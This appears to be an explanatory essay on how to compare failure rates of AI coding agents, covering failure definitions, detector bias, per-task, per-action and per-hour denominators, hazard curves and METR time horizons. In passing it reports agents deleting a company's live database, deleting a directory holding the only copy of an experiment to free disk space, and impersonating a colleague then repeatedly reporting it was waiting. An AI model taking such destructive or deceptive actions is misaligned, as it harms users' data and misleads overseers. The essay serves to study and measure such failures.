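### A definition that holds for two models

A comparison of two coding agents might count it as a failure whenever an agent, without the user's permission, deletes or overwrites data that the task did not require it to touch, or tries to and is stopped. This definition doesn't depend on the user's reaction. It would cover the deletion of PocketOS's database, whether or not the data was recovered.

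The final phrase matters because many products now block dangerous actions before they take effect. The analyst should count both attempts, which measure the model, and completed acts, which measure the whole product, including its safeguards and the people watching. In the invented example, attempts are 40, 8 and 40, which makes it clear which model is better. A developer choosing between models needs the count of attempts, while a customer worried about her data needs both counts.

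**Grading severity.** Without grades, a software warning and a lost database each count as one, which is roughly what happened to Apple's figures in early 2018. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* offers a useful scale. Waymo replayed takeovers in a simulator to find out what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, and the post lists the possible answers. They translate fairly easily to a command that a user refused:

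| What the replay shows | A similar case for an agent |
|---|---|
| The driver was over-cautious | The command was harmless |
| Another road user caused the danger | Another system had failed |
| The car was stuck or blocked traffic, at no risk to anyone | The agent repeats a step without progress |
| The car would have done something unwanted but safe | The agent reformats files it had no reason to touch |
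| The car would have done something dangerous, but nobody was there | The agent deletes a table that happens to be empty |
| The car would have hit something, with anything from a light touch to a death | The agent destroys live records or sends money to the wrong account |

Anyone comparing failure rates has to decide in advance which rows count as failures, and should publish each row separately so that readers can apply a different definition. An analyst comparing models has good reason to combine the last two rows, because the agent behaved equally badly in both, with only luck separating them, and the larger count gives a steadier rate. An insurer will care more about the last row alone.

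Replays are easier for agents than for cars in one respect, because the log contains the exact command and an engineer can run it on a copy of the system. But often no faithful copy exists, and an agent may choose differently each time it continues from the same point, so one replay is not enough. A more basic problem is that replaying refused commands misses the bad ones that users allowed, so a fair count needs a random sample of all sessions, including those in which nobody objected.

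If the old model's failures come from users' complaints and the new model's from an automatic monitor, the comparison measures the change in detection method along with the change in model. As with Anthropic's risk scores, the same version of the same detector should examine both sets of logs, without knowing which agent produced which session. It should check the files and records the agent changed as well as the agent's own account, because a newer model may simply be better at describing its work.

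The analyst also has to allow equal time for each model's failures to be found. A broken receipts page may go unnoticed for weeks, so if the old model has been in use for six months and the new one for two weeks, a larger share of the old model's failures will have been found. The analyst can correct for this by counting only failures found within, say, 30 days of each session, but the new model's count won't be complete until its last session is 30 days old.

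A fair comparison requires using the same detector for both models, but that isn't enough, because the detector may catch a larger share of one model's failures than the other's. Suppose each model fails 50 times in 10,000 tasks, and the detector catches 40 of the old model's failures but only 20 of the new model's, which are subtler. The new model will appear to fail half as often. To check for this, engineers can plant known failures in sessions from each model and see how many the detector finds.

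False alarms also distort the comparison when failures are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good tasks. If 50 of 10,000 tasks fail, it flags about 140, of which only 40 are real failures. If the new model halves the failures to 25, the detector flags about 120, so a 50% drop in failures looks like a 14% drop. Having people check every flagged task, without knowing which model produced it, removes most of this error.

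Developers will also improve their detectors, and they should not have to keep using a poor one to keep old figures comparable. They can run the new detector over the old model's sessions and replace the old rate with the new result. That works only if they kept a sample of the old sessions with enough detail to show what the agent did.

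## Failures per task, per action and per hour

After counting both models' failures in the same way, an analyst needs to divide them by a measure of exposure. The obvious measures in agents' logs are the number of tasks people gave the agent, the number of actions it took and the number of hours it ran. Which model has the lower failure rate can depend on the measure she chooses, even when every count is correct.

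Suppose generations A and B are successive versions of one agent. Each handles 100,000 tasks in its first month, but people give B longer tasks.

| | Generation A | Generation B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average actions per task | 20 | 100 | 5 times as many |
| Average running time per task | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 times as long |
| Failures | 200 | 500 | 2.5 times as many |
| Failures per 1,000 tasks | 2 | 5 | 2.5 times as high |
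| Failures per 100,000 actions | 10 | 5 | half as high |
| Failures per 100 hours | 6 | 5 | about 17% lower |

A critic can report that B fails two and a half times as often as A, and B's developer can report that B is twice as reliable, without either of them inventing a number.

The size of the average task links the three rates:

failures per task = failures per action × actions per task = failures per hour × hours per task.

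B's failure rate per task was 2.5 times A's, but its tasks took five times as many actions and three times as long. Its failure rate was therefore 0.5 times A's per action (2.5 ÷ 5) and 0.83 times A's per hour (2.5 ÷ 3). If a developer publishes one of these rates along with the average number of actions and hours per task, readers can calculate the other two.

### Failures per task

The per-task rate suits a user deciding whether to hand over a piece of work, or a business that pays for each completed job. The comparison is fair when both generations receive tasks of similar size and difficulty, as they do when a tester gives them the same list. In ordinary use, the two generations' tasks rarely stay similar for long. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that even in tests, the ranking of agents changes with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty.

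Splitting work into more tasks lowers the per-task failure rate without making the agent safer. Suppose B's users split each 100-action job into five tasks of 20 actions. B still takes 10 million actions and fails 500 times, but the work now counts as 500,000 tasks. Its rate drops from 5 failures per 1,000 tasks to 1, which is half of A's. A redesigned product could cause this by prompting people to start a new task for each stage of a project.

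Counting only failed tasks also misses harm done during tasks that succeed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs on benchmark tasks in software engineering, computer use and science, and flagged 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. A per-task rate should include every failure the analyst has defined, even those in tasks that otherwise succeeded.

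### Failures per action

Dividing by actions shows how often the agent goes wrong for each thing it does. This helps a developer compare agents whose jobs differ mainly in length, or estimate how many alerts a monitoring team will handle. Sometimes it is the only rate possible, as with the API records that Anthropic cannot link into sessions. The comparison is fair if an action means roughly the same thing for both generations.

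Adding trivial actions lowers the failure rate per action without preventing any failures. Suppose an update to B adds 100 harmless file reads to each task. B now takes 20 million actions, so its 500 failures amount to 2.5 per 100,000 actions instead of 5. An analyst can limit this effect by counting only actions that change something, or go further and weight actions by risk.

A newer model's failure rate per action can also rise just because it takes fewer actions. A model that writes one script to make 30 edits takes one action where its predecessor took 30. If it fails as often per task, its per-action rate will be much higher.

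An agent that gets into trouble also takes more actions, which increases the number its failures are divided by. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. A single failure is 5% of 20 actions but 1.25% of 80, so the struggling agent looks four times as reliable.

In one of their cases, a tester told an agent in a simulated software company to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where some code was. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 steps reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions in all, and only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A per-action rate would count this as one failure in 98 actions.

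### Failures per hour

An hourly rate shows how many failures to expect while an agent is running. It suits an agent that works continuously, such as one that monitors a company's servers, and it helps a manager decide how many people to keep on call. It is a fair way to compare two models only if they work at about the same speed.

Speed alone can reverse the hourly comparison. If B took the same actions and made the same mistakes but ran twice as fast, it would take 5,000 hours instead of 10,000. Its failure rate would double from 5 to 10 per 100 hours, and B would go from 17% better than A to 67% worse. Waiting lowers the hourly rate. The agent that Jellyfish Research found idling for three hours during an automated build added those hours to its denominator while doing nothing that could fail.

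When subagents work in parallel, an hour can mean an hour on the clock or an hour of one subagent's running time. Suppose B splits each task equally among three subagents that work at the same time. The task takes two minutes by the clock, but the subagents run for six minutes in total. B fails 15 times per 100 clock hours and 5 times per 100 agent-hours. The developer can use either figure, provided they say which it is and use the same measure for both generations.

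Dividing failures by the hours a skilled person would need for the work avoids these problems, because that number stays the same when an agent runs faster, reads extra files or uses more subagents. But somebody has to time people doing the tasks or estimate how long they would take, as OpenAI's researchers did for Codex requests.

### Flight hours and departures

Aviation has a similar choice of denominator. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). But much of a flight's danger comes at take-off and landing, so accident statistics often divide by departures instead.

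Suppose two airlines each have one accident per million flights, but one flies one-hour routes and the other flies ten-hour routes. The long-haul airline has a tenth as many accidents per hour, although passengers face the same risk per flight on either airline. Dividing by hours is better for a part that could break at any moment, such as an engine, and dividing by flights is better for a risk that comes with each flight, whatever its length.

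Some of an agent's risk arises once per task, and some grows with the number of actions. An agent that misunderstands its instructions usually does so near the start, whether the job takes 20 actions or 200. An agent that might mistype a destructive command could do so each time it writes one. Dividing failures by tasks treats all the risk as the first kind, and dividing by actions treats it all as the second.

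Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the start of a run is important. In 95 failed runs, the fault that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through. The fault may appear so early partly because agents carry on long after they have gone wrong, as in the Alex Turner case, which makes the run longer. The 18% is also approximate, because the researchers used a language model to locate the faults, and it sometimes placed them before or after the step that human labellers had marked as decisive.

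### Compounding

People often convert a per-action rate into a per-task one with a simple formula. If each action has a chance *p* of causing a failure, the chance of getting through *n* actions without one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that a task of *n* actions fails is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each action fails with probability *p* = 0.001, a task of 50 actions fails 4.9% of the time and a task of 500 actions fails 39% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate that with a 1% chance of failure per action, tasks of 69 actions or more fail more than half the time.

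For small risks, the formula gives almost the same answer as multiplying *n* by *p*, which gives 5% for the 50-action task. For the 500-action task, multiplication gives 50% instead of 39%, because it counts a task with several failures more than once. Failures in the example of A and B are too rare for this difference to matter.

The formula assumes that the *hazard*, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, is the same at every step. It also assumes that one failure ruins the task. Wang and colleagues treat the formula only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can make another more likely.

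### An agent's half-life

The best-known test of constant hazard uses data from the research organisation METR. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the agent's time horizon.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard, meaning a constant rate of failure per hour of task length, explains METR's results. An agent would then have a half-life. If it completes half of one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Task length is the time a person would need, so the agent's own speed does not matter.

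If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Ord checked this against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at that point. Its two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

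People did not fit the pattern so well. Human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks (Ord's paper gives about 6%, which is the figure for six hours). Their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at fixing their mistakes, or that the graph may mix people of different abilities.

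In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ).

Here *s* sets the scale and *k* controls how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* for agents clustered around 0.6 and were significantly below 1 for every model. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

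The difference is largest for tasks that agents almost always complete. If an agent completes half of one-hour tasks, a constant hazard implies that it would be 99% reliable on tasks that take a person 52 seconds. With *k* = 0.6, it would be that reliable only on tasks that take three seconds. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain". This is a serious limit for studies of deployed agents, because generations A and B both succeed on more than 99% of their tasks and METR's data provide little evidence about that range.

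### Can a curve show that the hazard falls?

Even a perfectly measured falling hazard curve would not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a 10% chance of failure at every step, and half are easy, with a 1% chance. The average hazard at the first step is 5.5%. After ten steps, about two-thirds of the hard tasks have failed, so most of the remaining tasks are easy and the average hazard has fallen to 3.5%. After 30 steps it is 1.5%, although the hazard within each task has stayed constant.

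Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves that the curves METR and others have fitted cannot rule out a hazard that rises during a task, however good the data.

Zhao solves this by using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises as the agent works, success at the two-hour task is less likely, and if the hazard falls, it is more likely. An analyst can therefore compare how often agents succeed twice at tasks of one length with how often they succeed once at longer tasks. Differences in difficulty between tasks do not distort the comparison, because both runs in a pair are of the same task.

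METR has published the results of individual runs in two releases. Zhao found no model in either release whose main results clearly pointed to a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older release, the main results pointed to a rising hazard. The results from the newer release were less clear. Three of the five strong models on which the stricter version of the test could be run showed a rising hazard. But when Zhao separated tasks whose human times were measured by timing testers from tasks whose human times were estimated, no strong model clearly showed a rising hazard in either group.

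These results depend on assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data. They assume that runs of the same task are independent, that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, and that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so an apparently rising hazard could just mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to do it.

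Researchers therefore do not know whether an agent's hazard rises, falls or stays the same during a task. If it stays the same, dividing a job into five fresh tasks changes the failure rate per task but not the number of failures. Dividing the job would prevent some failures if the hazard rises and cause more if it falls.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Studies of individual steps give clearer evidence against the compounding formula. Rahman and colleagues used labels that marked each step of a run as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

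Some of that jump may come from hard tasks, which produce more mistakes throughout. But Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent's accuracy fell after researchers planted errors in its history, so mistakes probably cause further mistakes.

Because errors cluster, it is hard to convert an error rate per action into a rate per task. If Rahman and colleagues' figures for software engineering held throughout a run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. Their software runs averaged 28 steps, and at a 4.8% error rate the compounding formula gives a 75% chance that a run of that length contains a mistake. But an agent that has made no mistake so far has only a 3% chance of making one at the next step, so the chance over 28 steps is about 57%. The formula overstates the number of affected runs because many of the wrong steps are in runs that already contained a mistake.

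To estimate a hazard, an analyst should count only the first failure in each run and divide by the actions taken up to that point. In the Alex Turner case, that means counting the actions up to the renaming and ignoring the 81 steps of waiting. This won't work for every failure, because in about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually and had no single turning point.

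Agents also recover from some mistakes, though how often varies widely. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The share was 72% in software engineering, where failing tests expose errors, but only 19% in computer use. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues counted a recovery whenever the agent fixed the error itself, even if it later failed the task. By that measure, agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors in web and desktop tasks, and the share ranged from about a third to two-thirds across four sets of runs. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of its wrong steps.

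A new generation could therefore make as many mistakes per action as the old one and still fail at far fewer tasks. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures. An agent on track has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and after an error, each further step has a 5% chance of turning it into an irreversible failure. If the agent never recovers, about one run in ten lasts 100 steps without an irreversible failure. With a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error, about six in ten do. An analyst who measured only how often the agents make errors while on track would see no difference between them.

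### What the hazard means for generations A and B

Whether B is better than A on the same work depends on how often A would have failed on tasks as long as B's. Nobody gave A those tasks, so an analyst has to make an assumption about how failures increase with task length.

| Assumption about A's chance of failing a task | A's expected failures on 100,000 tasks of 100 actions | B's 500 failures are |
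|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on length | 200 | 2.5 times as many |
| Grows with length to the power 0.6 | about 525 | about the same |
| Constant hazard per action | about 995 | about half as many |

The top row reproduces the per-task comparison and the bottom row reproduces the per-action one. Choosing a denominator therefore means making an assumption about length, even if the analyst never states it. Under the middle assumption, B does as well as A.

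Zhao's objection does not rule out the middle row, because METR's curves do measure how failure varies between short and long tasks, which is the question here. But the 0.6 figure comes from benchmark tasks that agents often fail, with length measured by how long humans take. No published evidence shows that it applies to rare failures in deployed agents, or to length measured in actions. If the logs allow it, comparing A and B only on tasks of similar length avoids having to guess how failure varies with length.

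### Two agents with the same failure rate

A failure rate per task also doesn't show which tasks fail. Suppose two agents each fail at 10% of their tasks. One always fails at the same tenth and succeeds at the rest, while the other has a 10% chance of failing at any task on any day. A customer can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but she can't avoid the second agent's failures this way.

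Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures meant to capture differences like this one, in four groups:

| Group | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of one task give the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much success drops when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the request |
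| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures, plus a score that combines the two |
| Safety | The share of tasks with no violation of the rules, and how severe the violations are |

They run each task five times. Outcome consistency for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With many runs, the first agent in the example would score 1 and the second 0.64, although they fail equally often.

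To score safety, the researchers multiply the chance that a task contains a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 2% of tasks gets the same score, 0.995, as one that commits a serious violation in 0.5% of tasks, so the violation rate and average severity are worth reading separately. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters.

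In tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on a benchmark of simulated customer service and barely at all on one of general assistant tasks. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. But the newest models broke the rules markedly less often.

These safety figures are rates per task, which work well when every model gets the same benchmark tasks. For deployed agents, they would have the same problems with longer jobs and split work. The benchmark is also small. After the researchers removed tasks with known errors, 26 customer service tasks remained, or 130 runs per model at five runs each. At generation A's rate of 2 failures per 1,000 tasks, 130 runs would have about a 77% chance of containing no failures.

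## Failures per unit of autonomy or risk

Failure rates per task, per action and per hour don't account for how closely anyone was watching the agent or how much was at stake. An email that a person checks before the agent sends it and an email that the agent sends to 5,000 customers overnight each count as one action. An analyst could try to account for the difference by dividing failures by the amount of autonomy the agent had, or by the number of chances it had to do lasting harm.

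### No agreed unit

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of autonomy. Anthropic's February study uses the word "somewhat informally" and offers no formal definition. Jellyfish Research chose not to define it and instead sorted agents by turn length and human involvement. One framework that Anthropic lists, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, has five levels based on the user's role, from operator to observer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four dimensions of an agent, alongside efficacy, generality and goal complexity.

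Levels are useful for describing an agent, but they cannot serve as a denominator because they can't be added. Hours of running time can be summed across tasks, but a task at level 2 and a task at level 3 don't add up to five units of autonomy or risk. An analyst needs something she can count, and the candidates are minutes without human input, actions taken without approval, the time a skilled person would need for the work, a score given by a model, and irreversible actions.

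### Minutes without human input

Software can time how long an agent works between human inputs. Long gaps matter because an early mistake can keep doing damage until somebody comes back.

However, the total time without input is almost the same as running time, because in an interactive session the agent works only between inputs. Dividing failures by that total therefore gives roughly the hourly rate, which is sensitive to speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which generates output 2.5 times as fast as usual, would raise the rate without the model making any more mistakes.

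She can instead count only the minutes after, say, the tenth without input, so that a 45-second turn contributes nothing and a 45-minute turn contributes 35 minutes. This is closer to what people mean by leaving an agent alone, but the ten-minute cutoff is arbitrary, and moving it could change which generation looks better. She also has to decide whether clicking "approve" counts as input.

A lack of input also does not mean that nobody is there, because a developer who watches the screen for 40 minutes without typing leaves the same record as one who goes out to lunch.

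### Actions taken without approval

Products that ask for permission can log each request and answer, so it is easy to count the actions that ran without approval. In a hypothetical example, generations A and B each handled 100,000 tasks. A took 400,000 of its 2 million actions without approval, and 120 of its 200 failures arose in those actions. B took 4 million of its 10 million actions without approval, and 440 of its 500 failures arose in them.

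- A: 120 ÷ 400,000 = 3.0 failures per 10,000 unapproved actions
- B: 440 ÷ 4,000,000 = 1.1 failures per 10,000 unapproved actions

B failed two and a half times as often as A per task but 63% less often per unapproved action. The rate per unapproved action comes closer than most to measuring the model itself, because nobody was checking each action and stopping the bad ones.

The measure is not useful when approval is a weak check. With reviewers like Anthropic's paid testers, requiring approval makes a dangerous command only about 14% less likely to run, so approved and unapproved actions are fairly similar in risk. One approval can also cover many actions, since a user who approves a script approves everything it does.

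Automatic review makes it harder to separate approved actions from unapproved ones. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each action, and an analyst could reasonably count those actions as either. If she counts them as unapproved, the exposure jumps on the day the default changed, and the failure rate will probably shift too.

### The time a skilled person would need

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR introduced a scale that rates tasks by how long they take humans. An analyst could use this scale by estimating that time for each task users gave an agent, then adding up the hours.

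An analyst should not divide failures by a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, because that measures what the model can do in a test, not how much work people gave it. Time horizon is also easy to confuse with running time. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two, because METR's figure is the time a person would need for a task in an idealized test, while its own is the time Claude took on real work, where users interrupt and Claude stops to ask questions.

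Suppose a skilled person would need half an hour for A's average task and two hours for B's. A then did 50,000 human-hours of work and B did 200,000, so A failed 4 times per 1,000 human-hours and B failed 2.5 times.

Unlike a count of actions or minutes, this measure reflects how much work the agent did. It does not reflect how much harm a mistake could do, so two hours spent on a company logo count as the same exposure as two hours spent moving a live customer database. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones, one of which is that very few METR tasks have penalties for mistakes.

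The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. If an agent fails 1% of its two-minute tasks and 1% of its 30-minute tasks, it fails 30 times per 100 human-hours on the short ones and twice on the long ones. If its users moved from the short tasks to the long ones, the agent would look 15 times as reliable without having changed.

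Figures from real work show a similar effect. According to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If every other task counts as a failure and the typical lengths are three and six hours, the agents fail about 18 times per 100 human-hours on the shorter tasks and 11 times on the longer ones. The hourly rate is about 40% lower on the longer tasks, even though the agents fail at a larger share of them. Part of this gap arises because a task can fail only once, however long it is, but a constant-hazard calculation, which allows for that, still leaves a gap of about a third.

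Success also varied by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring model training, but only 25% of jobs writing code to run and serve models. In March, they completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents different work as the models improved, so the doubling since then may not be due entirely to better models.

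Task length also depends on which skilled person is timed. METR uses the times of a generally skilled programmer, but Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. He estimates that the real tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about 9 minutes long inside Google and 16 inside OpenAI. Estimates on METR's scale, extrapolated from a general index of model ability, are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

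Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. The size of the gap is uncertain because he adjusted the OpenAI figure himself for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and the figures he compares it with are projections. But an analyst who used a generalist's times for one generation and a specialist's for the other could make either generation look several times better.

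### Why long tasks are hard to time

METR's estimates are least certain for the longest tasks, which are also the ones where a new model is likely to differ from an old one. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

She gives two reasons. The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short or medium ones, and METR more often has to guess how long the long ones would take people. The best models could also do nearly everything in the suite. METR finds a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures at different task lengths, and it needs some failures to locate the point where the curve crosses 50% success. In January METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the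 latest models could not do.

As agents fail fewer of the test tasks, the choice of statistical model matters more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR also added a warning to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

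METR updated its results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

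Longer tasks produce more failures to count, but it is still hard to estimate how long people would take to do them. Models also did much worse on tasks without a checkable answer. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week of coding and a week of work without checkable answers count as the same exposure in human-hours, but their chances of failure are very different.

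Even a precise 50% horizon would reveal little about rare failures, as Ord's uncertain 99% horizons showed. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar. The horizon changes a great deal with the success rate required. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours at 50% success but only about four hours at 80%.

Errors in the human times distort a comparison less if they affect both models equally. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of such errors on METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post. METR had averaged the times of people who succeeded, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10%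 in every variation, because these errors shift old and new models together.

They might not shift together if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not check whether it did. A comparison of A and B has the same weakness. If the estimates are double the true values for both generations' tasks, both failure rates double and B's is still lower. If they are double the true values only for B's longer tasks, B did 100,000 human-hours of work and its rate is 5 per 1,000 instead of 2.5, which is worse than A's rate of 4.

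### A model's score for autonomy

A model can read the log and rate how independently the agent acted, which the other measures miss. On the ten-point autonomy scale in Anthropic's study, a low score meant the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant it was operating independently. An agent that runs 50 commands dictated by a user may otherwise have the same log as one that comes up with those commands itself.

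Anthropic uses the scores to compare actions with one another and set no rigid criteria for each level, so an 8 need not mean twice the autonomy of a 4. Which agent has the lower failure rate per point can therefore depend on the numbers the judge assigns, even if the order of the actions stays the same. Suppose one agent takes 1,000 actions scored 4 and fails 4 times, while another takes 1,000 actions scored 8 and fails 7 times. The first fails once per 1,000 points and the second 0.88 times. If the judge had scored the second agent's actions 6 instead, it would fail 1.17 times per 1,000 points and look worse than the first.

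An analyst can avoid this by counting the actions that score at or above a threshold, such as 7. Counts can be added together, and they only require the judge to place each action on the correct side of the threshold.

Autonomy and risk also differ. In Anthropic's data, automated checks that a system was still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Dividing failures by autonomy points would count each routine check as almost three times as much exposure as each time the chemicals are moved. Dividing by risk points would give the chemical task more weight, but risk scores aren't amounts either.

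### Irreversible actions

Another way to account for risk is to divide failures by the number of actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or an email. Each one is a separate opportunity for lasting harm, and extra file reads, faster hardware and idle waiting don't change the count.

Suppose A took 10,000 irreversible actions, of which 2 were harmful failures, and B took 100,000, of which 30 were. B's rate is then 3 per 10,000 against A's 2, which reverses the ranking again. B fails less often than A per action taken without approval, but more often per irreversible action. People may have trusted B with harder decisions, such as issuing refunds where A had only sent reminders. The gap could also be due to chance, because A had only two harmful failures.

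Whether an action is irreversible depends on the system as well as the command. Deleting a file can be permanent on one machine but easy to undo on another that keeps old versions. PocketOS appeared to have permanently lost its live database until the hosting provider recovered it. Reversible actions can also cause serious harm. A nurse can easily correct a wrong dose in a patient's record, but the correction prevents harm only if she makes it before someone gives the drug.

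The rate can also rise when a model becomes more cautious and causes fewer harmful failures. Suppose the next version of B saves doubtful emails as drafts for a person to send. It takes 50,000 irreversible actions instead of 100,000 and causes 20 harmful failures instead of 30. Its users suffer a third fewer harmful failures, but its rate rises from 3 to 4 per 10,000 irreversible actions.

Because irreversible actions are rare, small labelling errors can distort the comparison. If a classifier finds every irreversible action but also mislabels 1% of the reversible ones, it adds about 20,000 to A's count of irreversible actions and 99,000 to B's. The failure rates drop to 0.67 per 10,000 for A and 1.5 for B, so B's rate looks more than twice A's instead of one and a half times.

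### Matching the failures to the exposure

In any failure rate, the numerator must count only failures that arose within the exposure the denominator measures. If the denominator is unapproved actions, for example, the numerator should be failures from unapproved actions, not all failures. The table shows what happens to A and B when total failures are divided by unapproved actions.

| Failures per 10,000 | A | B | B compared with A |
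|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in unapproved actions ÷ unapproved actions | 3.0 | 1.1 | 63% lower |
| *All* failures ÷ unapproved actions | 5.0 | 1.25 | 75% lower |
| Harmful failures in irreversible actions ÷ irreversible actions | 2 | 3 | 50% higher |
| *All* failures ÷ irreversible actions | 200 | 50 | 75% lower |

In the second and fourth rows, failures unrelated to the exposure inflate A's rate more than B's. For irreversible actions, this makes B appear four times as good as A, although B does worse.

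Assigning each failure to the right exposure can be difficult. A user might approve a plan that names the wrong table, and the agent might delete that table an hour later without asking, so that a mistake in an approved step causes damage in an unapproved one. The analyst could assign the failure to the first action that met her definition of failure, here the deletion, and apply that rule to both generations. Rahman and colleagues found that some failures build up gradually and have no such action, so she should report how many of each generation's failures she could not place.

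### Credit for supervising less

Dividing failures by autonomy can make a developer look safer for supervising less. Suppose users approve 6 million of B's 10 million actions, and 60 failures get past them. B's developer then stops asking for approval, and failures among those 6 million actions rise to, say, 120. B now has 560 failures instead of 500, but its rate per 10,000 unapproved actions falls from 1.1 to 0.56.

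The number of failures per unapproved action falls when a company stops requiring approval for actions that fail less often than those already taken without it. If users had been approving mainly the dangerous actions, removing the requirement would raise the rate instead. But a company can choose which approvals to drop, and dropping them for safe actions first would lower the rate each time.

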